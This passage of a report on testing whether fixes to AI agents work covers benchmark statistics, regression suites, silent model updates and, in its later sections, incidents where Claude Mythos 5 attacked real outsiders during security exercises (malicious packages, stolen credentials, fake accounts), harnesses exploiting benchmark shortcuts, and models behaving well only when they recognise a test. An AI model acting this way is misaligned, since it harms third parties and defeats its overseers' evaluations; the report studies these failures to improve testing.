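where κ is the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are candidates. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. If the patches share none of the error, the overstatement here is 1.77 × 42/7.6, or about 10 points. The winning patch would show a failure rate of about 16%, but its true rate would be about 26%. The engineer would believe that it had removed more than half of the failures when it had removed about a third.

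With 400 conversations per patch, the overstatement falls to 2 points. The winning patch is also slightly better, with a true rate of about 24%, because luck affects the choice less.

Several 2026 studies measured the same effect with programs that automatically rewrite a prompt and keep the version with the best score. Hu and Tang ran one called GEPA on sorting questions by type (TREC) and bank customers' requests by topic (Banking77). Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried GEPA and a similar program, SkillOpt, on mathematics problems and on questions that require combining several passages. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes research answers with citations, and kept the topics of its test tasks separate from those used for the search. The gains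 below are in points out of 100:

| Program and task | Cases used to choose | Gain on those cases | Gain on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, bank requests | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, research agent | 24 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics (DeepSeek model) | 50 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, mathematics (DeepSeek model) | 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, multi-passage questions (Qwen model) | 100 | 15.6 | −3.2 |

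The two 6-point gains in mathematics looked the same during the search, but only one carried over. Giummarra and colleagues simulated how large a gain luck alone would produce. For SkillOpt, which had made 20 attempts on 50 problems, luck would typically produce a gain of 6.2 points, so its 6.0-point gain was no evidence of improvement. GEPA had compared only three candidates on 100 problems, and luck would have produced a gain of more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time. Their quick approximation replaces κ with √(2 ln *k*) for *k* candidates. For nine candidates this gives 2.10 instead of the exact 1.49, so it overstates the gain expected from luck.

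A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out cases.

Checking a fix on new cases takes little work. Hu and Tang let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, using only 16 cases to choose among the rewrites. When they scored the first and latest instructions on 64 cases not used in the search, the measured gain was no longer exaggerated on average. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred cases.

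Holding out cases helps avoid overestimating a fix's effect, but it doesn't make the fix better. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a rewrite on half of the cases and accepting it only if it did better on the other half too. The final instructions scored 1.6 points lower than those produced by simply keeping whatever scored best, a difference well within chance. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites improved on the instruction they replaced, depending on the model and task.

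### Held-out cases with the same shortcut

A random split protects against luck, but it doesn't help when the cases on both sides share a peculiarity. If every forbidden refund in the maker's records happens to involve a "Saver" fare, a patch that bans refunds on Saver fares will pass on the locked stories and fail when a customer with another kind of ticket asks for a forbidden refund.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option stating this was the right answer all 21 times. Three different programs for improving agents found this pattern and told the agent to pick that kind of option. On held-out questions from the same test, one small model with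 its new harness scored 60% overall, but it got 53 of 53 right when such an option was present and only 22 of 71 when it wasn't.

Ding and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in the improved harnesses, disabled the ones they found and measured how far the score fell. Across 21 settings with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. The figure depends on what counts as a shortcut. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, some of the new harnesses solved the tasks with fixed rules and never called the model. Those rules also worked on held-out games, including some kinds of task that the search had not used. Ding and colleagues still classify them as overfitting because they exploit how the benchmark builds its tasks. They warn that because such rules match fixed strings and patterns, they may fail on unfamiliar tasks after even small changes. The held-out games can't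 test for this failure because they come from the same benchmark.

Reading a fix for shortcuts can't replace held-out testing. Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra computation behind a new harness's 8.3-point gain for one Qwen model on real software issues, yet that harness did worse than the old one on held-out issues. Developers should both read the fix and test it on held-out cases, including some from a different source. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), for example, added five benchmarks that the first stage of its search had never used.

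### Automatic improvement against simple baselines

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether automatically improving an agent's harness (its rules and tools) works better than giving the unchanged agent more attempts. The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three models. In each of five rounds, a model read the agent's runs and rewrote the harness.

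When nobody could check the answers, the unchanged agent solved 68.2% of the tasks on average, and the agent with the rewritten harness solved 67.4%. The unchanged agent solved 72.3% when it could try five times and pick its own best attempt. When the tasks' tests could be used to pick out a correct attempt, the unchanged agent solved 82.0% in five tries. Over five rounds of rewriting the harness, the agent solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once, but with the best single harness it solved only 69.7%, compared with 67.6% with the original.

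Wang and colleagues rewrote the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average gain on those 34 was zero. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. They conclude that the method overfits severely, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The best harness had gained only about two points even on the tasks used to improve it, so there was little gain that could disappear on new tasks. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, a change of 1.2 or 1.4 points corresponds to a different result on about one run, so the test could also have missed a modest real gain. The study does establish that this method had no visible benefit on new tasks, and that spending the same budget on more attempts worked better.

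Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, an agent that could rewrite its whole harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8. But the agent rewrote the harness for each game separately, so the result doesn't show that the changes would help in another game.

### Gains measured on the training cases

Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, used a language model to improve prompts for GPT-4.1. In each round, the model scored the current prompt on a training set, sorted the failures into recurring types and edited the prompt to address them. The prompt that did best on a development set was then scored on a separate test set. With GPT-5 editing the prompts, scores on held-out questions from the same benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 68.4 on multi-passage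 questions, from 58.1 to 70.5 on mathematics and from 72.3 to 84.0 on financial formulas.

The study also compares how well different kinds of edit work, using the training set. It groups the edits by topic, such as arithmetic checks or the handling of units, and averages the change in score from one round to the next whenever an edit on that topic occurred. The edits were written in response to failures on these same questions, so a positive average shows that the score tended to rise on them but can't show that such an edit would help on new questions.

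One round often changes several things at once, so the results can't isolate the effect of a single edit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the results associations and don't claim that the edits caused the gains. They rescore the whole training set in every round, which avoids the false appearance of improvement that can come from rerunning only the failures. To find out what one edit does, they could delete it from the final prompt and run both versions on the test questions.

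Part of the held-out gains on the multi-passage questions may come from matching the form of the benchmark's answer key. The winning prompt tells the model to copy the shortest possible answer from the text, to write numbers as digits only and to answer yes or no in lowercase, and the benchmark is sensitive to the exact form of an answer. Those rules would raise the score on any number of held-out questions from the same benchmark, but they wouldn't help a user who would accept "about 100" as readily as "100".

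## What else did the fix change?

A fix can stop its target behavior but cause a new problem. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard against destructive commands also blocked a harmless edit to his documentation, because the command that made the edit quoted a forbidden one. To keep agents from working on outdated files, he added a timer that synchronized the files in the background. It kept running while agents were working, set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times, and sometimes caused file conflicts mid-session. A test that only checked for the original failures would have missed both problems.

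### Building a regression suite

A regression suite for the refund agent would include cases where the customer is owed a refund, questions about baggage, and the failures that earlier fixes repaired. The agent's maker would rerun these cases after every change.

Recorded incidents are one source of cases. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that replays part of a recorded run and executes the rest with new code. On six recorded failures, its tests failed when the code was faulty and passed when the code had a guard or a harmless change. The benchmark used simulated model replies, so the result applies to changes in the code around a model. It doesn't show that the program can test a prompt patch, which changes the replies.

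A test suite made only of past failures can't show whether a fix damaged behavior that had always worked, so it also needs ordinary tasks the system already handles well and harmless cases that resemble the failure. Canesse and colleagues found that performance on these harmless cases could drop sharply while the score on a general benchmark barely changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fresh set of cases as well as the permanent one.

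If a system's wording varies even without a fix, comparing new replies word for word with stored ones won't show what the fix changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to two older methods from software testing. Property-based testing checks a condition that every acceptable reply must meet, for example that any refund amount matches the one in the booking system. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between replies, for example that the refund stays the same when the customer lists two flights in the opposite order.

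The suite also needs a rule for when a lower pass rate counts as a regression. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a regression as a drop of more than a chosen amount. Each test can pass, fail or be inconclusive, which means there were too few runs to decide. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The estimate of 100 runs is probably too low, since the formula for comparing two failure rates gives about 200 runs of each version to detect a drop from 90% to 80%. But many agents are far cheaper to run. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about three cents each.

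Pooling related cases reduces the number of runs each one needs. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, recommend setting a threshold for each "slice", a group of similar cases. Single answers change too often to treat each change as a fault, while the average over the whole suite can hide a group that got much worse. In their test of how well models recognized toxic discussions on GitHub, 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong were about toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

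Developers should keep the result of every run, because a majority verdict can hide a decline. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) compares versions of the software used to test a model that judges whether events in videos are physically possible. After one revision, overall accuracy had not fallen, but 74 of the 190 tests that had passed in every configuration no longer did. The majority verdict was still correct in 35 of those 74, so checking only majority verdicts would have missed them.

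Cases can also become outdated. If the airline extends its refund deadline from 30 days to 60, an agent that correctly grants a refund on day 45 will fail a case that expects a refusal. The maker then has to correct the case and score both versions of the agent against the new answer.

### Choosing which cases to rerun

When the full suite is too expensive to run after every edit, developers have to choose which cases to run. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, studied models that engineers had altered to run faster. They compared the old and new versions case by case, using a one-sided McNemar's test, which checks only for decline, and could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%. Only cases with changed results affect this test, so they recommend removing cases whose results are unlikely to change. This let them cut one benchmark by almost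 half while keeping most of the informative cases. Removing cases is riskier with prompt fixes, because a new instruction may break cases that no earlier change affected.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) chooses cases based on what was changed. The paper tests this method on agents that repair software issues. The old version first runs the whole suite, and CASPER computes measures from the logs, such as how much the agent switched between reading code, editing and testing. It then divides the suite into slices of cases that have similar measures and mostly pass or mostly fail, and trains a model to predict failure from the same measures.

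After a change, the developer runs the new version on only a few representative cases from each slice. CASPER ranks the slices by how much their predicted risk of failure has risen, and the developer reruns the highest-ranked slices first. This order found regressed slices more effectively than a random order in every dataset and at every budget tested. However, a random order is a weak baseline, and one of the measures compares the agent's edits with a known correct repair, which a customer conversation doesn't have.

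### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the maker of the refund agent also tests 200 customers with valid claims. The old version grants 190 of the claims and the patched one grants 186. The patched version denies 8 claims that the old one granted and grants 4 that it denied. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.39, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 90% interval for the change runs from an improvement of 0.8 percentage points to a decline of 4.8, so the patched agent could be wrongly denying nearly five more valid claims in every hundred.

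An equivalence test, like Kaplan's for the compressed model, reverses the burden of proof. The maker chooses a margin (the largest acceptable change) in advance, and the whole 90% interval has to lie within it. Statisticians call this TOST, for "two one-sided tests", because one test rules out a decline larger than the margin and the other rules out an improvement larger than the margin. Someone who only wants to know whether a fix did harm needs just the first. If the versions are really equally good, the number of cases that gives this test an 80% chance of success is

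*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of cases on which the two versions get different results and *m* is the margin. In the example, *d* is 12 in 200, or 6%. Ruling out a decline of more than 2 points takes about 930 conversations, and ruling out one of more than 1 point takes about 3,700.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this formula for the two-sided test. Both halves of that test have to succeed, which happens only 60% of the time with this formula, so an 80% chance of success requires replacing 6.18 with 8.56. The correction strengthens Singh's main point, that published claims of equivalence rest on too little evidence. In one comparison, two compressed copies of a Qwen model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 math problems, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by one copy and 8.5% only by the other. Showing that the copies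 are equivalent to within 2 points would take 2,730 problems by Singh's formula and about 3,780 by the corrected one. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

A margin chosen after the test proves little, since any result will fit inside a wide enough one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this well by computing its margins from the data but presenting them only as the size of effect the test ruled out. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points beforehand and compared several systems with GPT-5.2 on 635 rules. A system built on GPT-5.3-chat passed, but the best one built on GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points. Each system produced only one output per rule, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

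### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt patch with a side effect that several weeks of testing did not detect. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. To curb this in its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic added a line to the system message that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, "unless the task requires more detail." Its evaluations found no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the line with the model on April 16, 2026.

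Users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since early March. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system message to measure what each one did, a method called ablation. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic took the line out on April 20.

The earlier tests ran for weeks, but longer testing doesn't help if the suite lacks the kind of task that got worse. A drop this small is also hard to detect. If two versions get different results on 10% of cases, a paired test needs about 870 cases to detect a 3-point decline. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the evaluation had or give an interval for the drop. With many lines and many evaluations, some drops will appear by chance, although this one appeared on two models, which makes chance a less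 likely explanation.

The cause was harder to find because Claude Code's model and system message both changed on April 16. Two earlier changes had also caused complaints. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and reversed that change on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the March 26 bug hard to reproduce, and finding its cause took over a week.

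*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, calls changing the model and prompt at the same time the riskiest kind of update, and advises testing each change separately before testing them together. This requires four versions: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) did this for an agent with new checks on its actions and a new library of cards. The checks alone raised the number of completed tasks from 21 to 31 out of 32 in each of two evaluations. Adding the cards left it at 31 in one and lowered it to 30 in the other, so the researchers kept the checks and withdrew the cards. Comparing only the original with the full revision would not have shown that the checks alone were enough to produce the improvement.

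Removing one line at a time takes less work, but it measures only that line's effect when all the others are present. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have been harmless in an earlier system message. The method can also miss the effects of instructions that overlap. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measured how often coding models followed a rule before and after it was deleted. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points on each of eight models, but by only 12 points when the same rule also appeared elsewhere. Someone who tested two copies separately could wrongly conclude that neither mattered and delete both.

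Anthropic has since said it will run a broad suite of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system message, separately for each model, and continue testing lines by removing them. It will restrict instructions written for one model to that model. It will wait before releasing changes that might make the agent less capable, then release them gradually, and more employees will use the exact version the public gets.

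InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the system message after the revert. The user wrote a program to counteract them and reported better results. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the program targeted five kinds of failure at once, so its success is weak evidence about the length limit.

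### How one instruction affects another

A rule about length can affect the quality of a model's code because every part of a prompt can influence how the model processes the text after it, through a mechanism called attention. Headings such as "Persona" or "Refund policy" may help the model tell the parts apart, but they don't limit what each part affects.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested this on an open-source agent, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that scores how well a job matches a candidate's CV on a scale from 1 to 5. They left the scoring instructions alone and changed other parts of the prompt. The agent scored 12 job descriptions three times under each of four conditions, for 144 runs in all:

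| Change to the prompt | Average score | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | – |
| 200 unrelated lines about evaluating recipes | 2.69 | −0.03 (−0.19 to +0.11) |
| An irrelevant job type added to the shared rules | 2.89 | +0.17 (+0.03 to +0.31) |
| New headings, symbols and section order | 2.64 | −0.08 (−0.25 to +0.08) |

The irrelevant job type raised the score for 8 of the 12 descriptions. It didn't change any of the agent's recommendations, so a test that checked only the recommendations would have missed the shift. The average shift was 0.63 times the standard deviation of the shifts across descriptions. With 12 descriptions, that gives a *p*-value of about 0.05 in a paired *t*-test, so the evidence is weak.

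The added text was also partly connected to the score. Lin and Liu chose to measure the CV match because it depends more directly than the agent's other scores on the table they had edited. Their results don't rule out an effect of changed format, though they claim otherwise. The 90% interval for that condition would run from about −0.22 to +0.06, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.17, the size of the shift they did detect, would have failed.

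The study is more useful as an example of how to test than as an estimate of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu recommend checking whether a set of instructions works the same way alone and within the full prompt, and repeating the tests after adding a module, changing the format or switching models. They found no such tests in the four open-source systems they examined. Testing every combination is impossible in a large system, since 10,000 add-on skills make about 50 million pairs.

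Instructions can also contradict each other openly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent without file tools kept trying to read files until it ran out of time. Adding a line that told it not to try fixed two of four test cases, but an emphatic order to read a file first remained higher up in the same section. Moving the new line above that order and stating that it took priority fixed all four. The paper emphasizes the line's position, but the wording also changed.

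Some rules improve individual steps but make the whole task fail more often. *SkillCycle* (2026) tested a rule for tasks in which an agent must put two objects in the same place. With the rule, the agent became more likely to choose some of the correct actions. But across three paired sets of runs, its successes fell from 15 to 9, because it took back objects it had already delivered or stopped making progress. The system retired the rule. *Decision Context* (2026) advises adding rules only after failures or corrections, and keeping them out of cases that the agent already handles well.

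### When fixes accumulate

The risk grows as a team adds instructions for one kind of work after another. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions had been adapted to writing tests for known bugs. The agent learned to write a test, check that it failed before a repair and passed afterwards, and then undo the repair. Undoing the repair makes sense when the customer wants only the test, but it would ruin a task where the customer wants the bug fixed. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measured such losses for three kinds of change to an agent's surroundings and found worst losses of 4%, 5% and 35%.

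Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this "harness-level forgetting", because the model itself stays the same while changes to its prompts, memory, skills or routing rules break what used to work. In their system, a model proposes such changes, and a separate check accepts one only if it improves the current task, keeps the output valid, and breaks no more than a set number of stored earlier cases. They varied that limit while a DeepSeek model worked through four reasoning tasks in sequence, with 80 stored cases from each earlier task. Forgetting is the average fall from each earlier task's best score to its final score:

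| Stored cases a change may break | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39% | 61.25% |
| 1 | 1.22% | 63.46% |
| 3 | 2.00% | 62.04% |
| No limit | 3.45% | 60.13% |

Forgetting rose steadily as the limit was relaxed, while accuracy showed no clear trend. Some forgetting occurred on the test questions even with a limit of zero, because the stored cases are only a sample of what could break.

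A strict limit can also block useful changes. When Kang and colleagues ran the same four tasks with a newer DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 76.1% without a limit and 70.7% with a limit of zero, and forgetting was below half a percent either way. Random variation probably makes strict limits block even more useful changes. If each stored case has a 2% chance of failing on any run, even an unchanged agent would pass all of 80 cases only 20% of the time. Running each case several times and limiting the drop in the average pass rate avoids rejecting a fix because of one unlucky run.

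### When the prompt stays the same and the model changes

A fix can also stop working when the company that provides the model updates it, even if the fix's author changes nothing. An early demonstration by Ma and colleagues used five GPT-3.5 models from 2022 and 2023. They treated each pair of models as a possible update and tested four prompts for recognizing toxic comments on two datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. Even when accuracy rose, at least one answer almost always went from right to wrong.

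The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on one dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two examples. The prompt with examples had been the less accurate of the two and became the more accurate. Developers who used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" got the new version without changing their code.

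*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offered names for specific versions, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. The general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Asking for a specific version avoids this kind of switch, but it doesn't give complete certainty, because none of the nine offered outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one described in the provider's safety evaluation.

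Some reported updates are hard to tell apart from other causes of changed results. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the measuring software could also produce an exact zero every time. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper attributes this to a possible change in infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could explain it just as well.

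Rerunning the suite on a schedule, even when nobody has edited anything, can reveal a provider's updates if the maker knows how much the results normally vary. *RADE* proposes tracking the share of requests for which the system chooses a different kind of outcome than before, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person. This share isn't zero even for an unchanged model. Kaplan notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT models from March and June 2023, they also asked the same version twice and got disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A share well above the usual level would suggest that the provider had changed something. The maker of the refund agent would then have to rerun both versions, because the measured drop from 8% to 2% would apply to a model its customers no longer use.

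## Has the behavior gone, or does the model recognize the test?

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its failure rate in tests can fall while its users see no change. Suppose a new version of the refund agent recognizes 75% of the test conversations as tests and never makes a forbidden promise in them, but still fails 8% of the time in the rest. If *r* is the share of conversations it recognizes, then

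measured rate = *r* × (failure rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − *r*) × (failure rate when it doesn't),

which is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 8%, or 2%. A real fix could produce the same 2%. But customers' conversations don't look like tests, so customers would still get forbidden promises 8% of the time.

Further training can unintentionally teach a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test. Suppose the maker trains the agent to decline forbidden refunds, using tidy conversations written by a language model that all reach the forbidden request by the third message. The agent can do well in training either by never promising forbidden refunds or by declining them only in conversations that fit this pattern. Testing on held-out conversations from the same source can't show which one it learned. A prompt patch doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach a model what tests look like,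 but a newer model may be better at recognizing them.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in the test is real and nobody can get hurt. The test then overstates the failure rate. Both problems came up in 2026, when researchers investigated why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real outsiders during security tests.

### Two attacks on real targets

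Both incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the first case. Mythos 5 had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published malicious software in a public library of code packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a real security company's database.

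The second happened in July 2026 at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer never approved it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) counts 19 such actions across the seven models AISI tested, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

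In both cases, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and called its own incident closer to an operational failure. By September, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of the original's actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its reasoning.

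If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Both organizations tested this by resuming the recorded run with changes to the evidence the model saw, then counting how often it continued the attack.

### Changing the evidence

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code to the project. In a run this long, the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that instead of the full history. The researchers first replaced words in this summary such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly implied that the people were simulated. They then added up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.

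Mythos 5 continued from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran Mythos 5 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16, and used a language model to judge whether Mythos 5 continued the attack. Preparing a further attack counted as continuing.

The edits did not change the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But with only about four edits, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A team that tested a fix by asking the model about its situation could have wrongly recorded a success here.

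The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs (95% interval 4% to 30%), compared with all 25 without the prohibition. As a prompt patch, the prohibition had a very large effect, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for attacks on real people. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a limit would usually appear in the system message or the user's request, where a model may give it more weight.

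Anthropic made similar edits to the record of its own incident, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking security certificates, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Anthropic then added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet. This stopped every upload by the original route, although in 22% of runs Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to upload.

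It isn't clear why one line worked there when 16 edits failed at AISI. AISI restarted its runs later in the attack and continued them for many more turns after the model had read the new information. The number of turns may matter a lot. When Anthropic put a reminder of the exercise's limits directly before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of runs. It stopped in 55% with one of its own turns in between, and in 40% with three. A test that places a new rule right before the critical decision will probably overstate how well the rule works in longer runs.

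### Why newer models score better

Both organizations also built simulated exercises to compare Mythos 5 with other models. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and reports results from 150 runs. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each two to five times per model.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
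|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |

The columns measure different things, since Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity. Its simulation also used a model that tried to draw out bad behavior, so the absolute rates are probably too high. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of that model's runs ended early at a length limit.

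Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but Mythos 5 was an unusually bad baseline. In Anthropic's test, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs.

Anthropic hypothesizes that changes in training account for the improvement. Its best evidence comes from two training branches that started from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5. One branch became the released model. The other got more training tasks meant to teach limits, including deliberately impossible ones that reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now calls omitting them a mistake.

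Anthropic compared the branches on 12 simulated scenarios. A language model graded how biased the reasoning was on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The shared starting point averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the branch with the extra tasks about 2.8.

This comes close to a comparison with and without a fix, but it doesn't settle whether the models recognized the test. The scenarios tempt a model to go beyond its limits, much as the extra training tasks do. The branch trained on more of those tasks could have learned to respect limits or to recognize such temptations as tests. Anthropic doesn't report how often each branch suspected it was being tested. The branches may also have differed in another way, because the released model's training penalized unnecessary clarifying questions.

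Järviniemi and colleagues give evidence that models may behave better because they recognize the test. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended). When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models did both much more often. The researchers also read the records from the replays of the real incident, which suggested that such suspicions were part of the reason Opus 5.5 didn't attack. They conclude that they can't be confident the lower rates come from better alignment.

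The models' stated reasons don't show whether the behavior has gone or the models recognized the test. When they held back from the attack, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that it was out of scope or harmful, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A better-trained model would write about scope and harm, but so might a model that had recognized the test.

The size of the drop is more informative. Suppose Opus 5 would attack 60% of the time, like Mythos 5, whenever it failed to recognize the test. For recognition alone to bring its overall rate down to 1%, it would have to recognize the test in more than 98% of runs. For Mythos 5.1, the figure is 99.5%. Recognition rates this high are possible, especially since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, but at least some real improvement seems likely.

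Any improvement may not hold once an attack is under way. When Järviniemi and colleagues had other models continue the recorded incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently attacked, even in conditions where they said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. Yet these two models almost never attacked in the fresh scenarios. They may have continued the attack because the summary they were given already described it in progress, which would mean the training has a gap. Another possible reason is that a record of real events looks less like a test than an invented scenario does, in which case the low rates in the fresh scenarios are partly due to test recognition.

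### Making tests harder to recognize

Evaluators can try to remove the signs that give a test away. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes an attempt to do this with three Claude models working as coding agents in a simulated AI company. The newest was a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. AISI took tasks its staff had done with Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. When asked, the models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the real ones.

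The models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary work because of the tasks they were given. A chance to sabotage safety research probably stands out however realistic the files and tools are. If a failure reappears in a more realistic setting, it had probably disappeared because the model recognized the test, but if it doesn't reappear, the model may still be recognizing the task.

Evaluators can also start a test partway through a recorded run. In a 2026 round of tests, UK AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. When it restarted models partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. As with the replayed attack, the models that continued may have done so because the sabotage was already under way or because the test seemed realistic.

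Testing is easier for the maker of the refund agent, because real customers ask for forbidden refunds. Their conversations can serve as the test, as in OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations.

### Splitting the results by suspicion

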